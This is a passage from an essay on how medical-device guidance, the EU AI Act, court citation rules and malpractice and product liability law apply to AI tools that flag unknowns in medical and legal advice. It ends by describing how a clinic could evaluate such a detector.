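In the United States, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which isn't binding. The 2022 version recommended that such software point out unknowns such as missing or corrupted patient data, which is close to recommending a detector of missing facts. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance, giving developers more freedom to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients,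 but a general chatbot may fall outside the device rules anyway if the company selling it makes no medical claims for it.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that sort emergency patients, decide who gets public benefits, or help judges research and apply the law. The high-risk list doesn't include a law firm's own research tool. Developers must state a system's accuracy and known limits in its instructions, but a general accuracy figure meets that duty even if individual answers carry no warning. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can override it and stay aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software like Michigan's might not be covered at all, because the Act doesn't treat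 programs that only follow rules written by people as AI.

Some laws require a notice that AI was involved. Since 2025, California has required clinics to label AI-written messages to patients about their health unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Patients can't tell from the label whether the advice is doubtful, and the plain AI notice in the warning-label experiment had no measurable effect on users' opinions.

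Court rules make whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. US federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before filing. Florida has added a requirement that signers verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Texas has proposed a similar rule, and California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify their citations. In England, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI didn't generate or influence the essential facts in their statements.

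These rules target invented and misused authorities, so a lawyer could follow them all and still miss an unknown. Suppose the subtenant's lawyer accurately cites two real decisions from other states and tells her that the statute protects her. The citations would pass a citation check, but no court whose decisions bind her judge has decided the point. She may turn down a good settlement because of that advice.

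Malpractice law is the usual remedy for bad advice, but it works poorly here. Courts ask whether the professional acted as a competent colleague might have, so using AI is neither automatically negligent nor an excuse. A patient also has to prove that the mistake caused the harm. The subtenant would generally have to show that she would have done better with proper advice, which is hard when nobody knows how a court would have ruled. If a detector failed to flag a question that divides doctors, and the doctor followed one responsible body of opinion, the patient may have no claim because the treatment wasn't negligent, even though she never learned that she had a choice.

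An injured person may also be able to sue the developer. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so if the system was put on the market after 9 December 2026, the person won't have to prove that anyone was careless. They will still have to prove that the system was defective, and courts haven't yet decided whether failing to flag an open question is a defect.

### Compared with what people have now

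The best argument for deploying detectors despite these risks is that people already use language models without detectors. Wu and colleagues report that two-thirds of American physicians use the models and one in five consult them for second opinions. If a hospital rejects a detector because it misses a fifth of the mistakes, its doctors may go on using models with no detector at all.

Evidence also suggests that the models can be safer than some alternatives. Wu and colleagues had ten internal medicine physicians work on 30 of their cases, using medical references and web searches but no AI. On safety, the strongest model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. Patients who can't see a specialist for months might therefore do better with a good model than with a generalist working without AI.

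But this comparison leaves out referral, which doctors do well. Every case in the study exists because a primary care doctor recognised a question they couldn't answer and sent it to a specialist. The physicians in the test had to answer without being able to refer, so the result doesn't show that a model is safer than a doctor who knows when to ask for help.

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may otherwise rely on a search engine or a neighbour's opinion. A model that prompts her to file her reply today helps her more than either, even if it flags too many unknowns. But she is less able than a lawyer to tell which flags matter, so testing the detector with lawyers wouldn't show whether it is safe for her.

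To test whether a detector helps, a clinic can first run it with the flags hidden and count how many answers it flags. It can then give fictional cases with planted mistakes to two groups of doctors, one with flags and one without, and compare how many mistakes each group catches and how many good answers each rejects. Once the system is in use, the doctors should keep checking a random sample of unflagged answers. In the clinic with 1,000 answers, 10 of the 760 unflagged answers were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain only one or two mistakes. The clinic would need months of sampling to notice if the detector started missing more.
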